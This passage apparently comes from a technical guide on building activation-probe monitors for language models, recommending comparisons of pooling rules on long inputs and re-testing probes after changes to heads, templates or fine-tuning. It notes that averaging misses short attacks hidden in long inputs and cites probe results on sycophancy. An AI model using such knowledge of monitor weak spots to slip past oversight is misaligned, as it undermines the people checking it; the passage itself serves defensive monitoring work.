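4. **Compare several pooling rules on inputs as long as those the monitor will face.** Evidence supports this step too. Averaging missed nearly all short attacks hidden in very long inputs, while rules based on the maximum raised more false alarms. Bajwa and Poesio found that last-token probes worked best for sycophancy, where the replies differed mainly at the end, but worst for high-stakes conversations.

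5. **Repeat the measurements after any change to the head, template or fine-tuning.** The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. For templates, this is an inference from the finding that last-token probes do worse when training and test texts end differently. A new head on a frozen model doesn't affect existing probes for properties of the input, but it may use different sites, so the developer should measure causal effects again and retest any probe that predicts the model's output.
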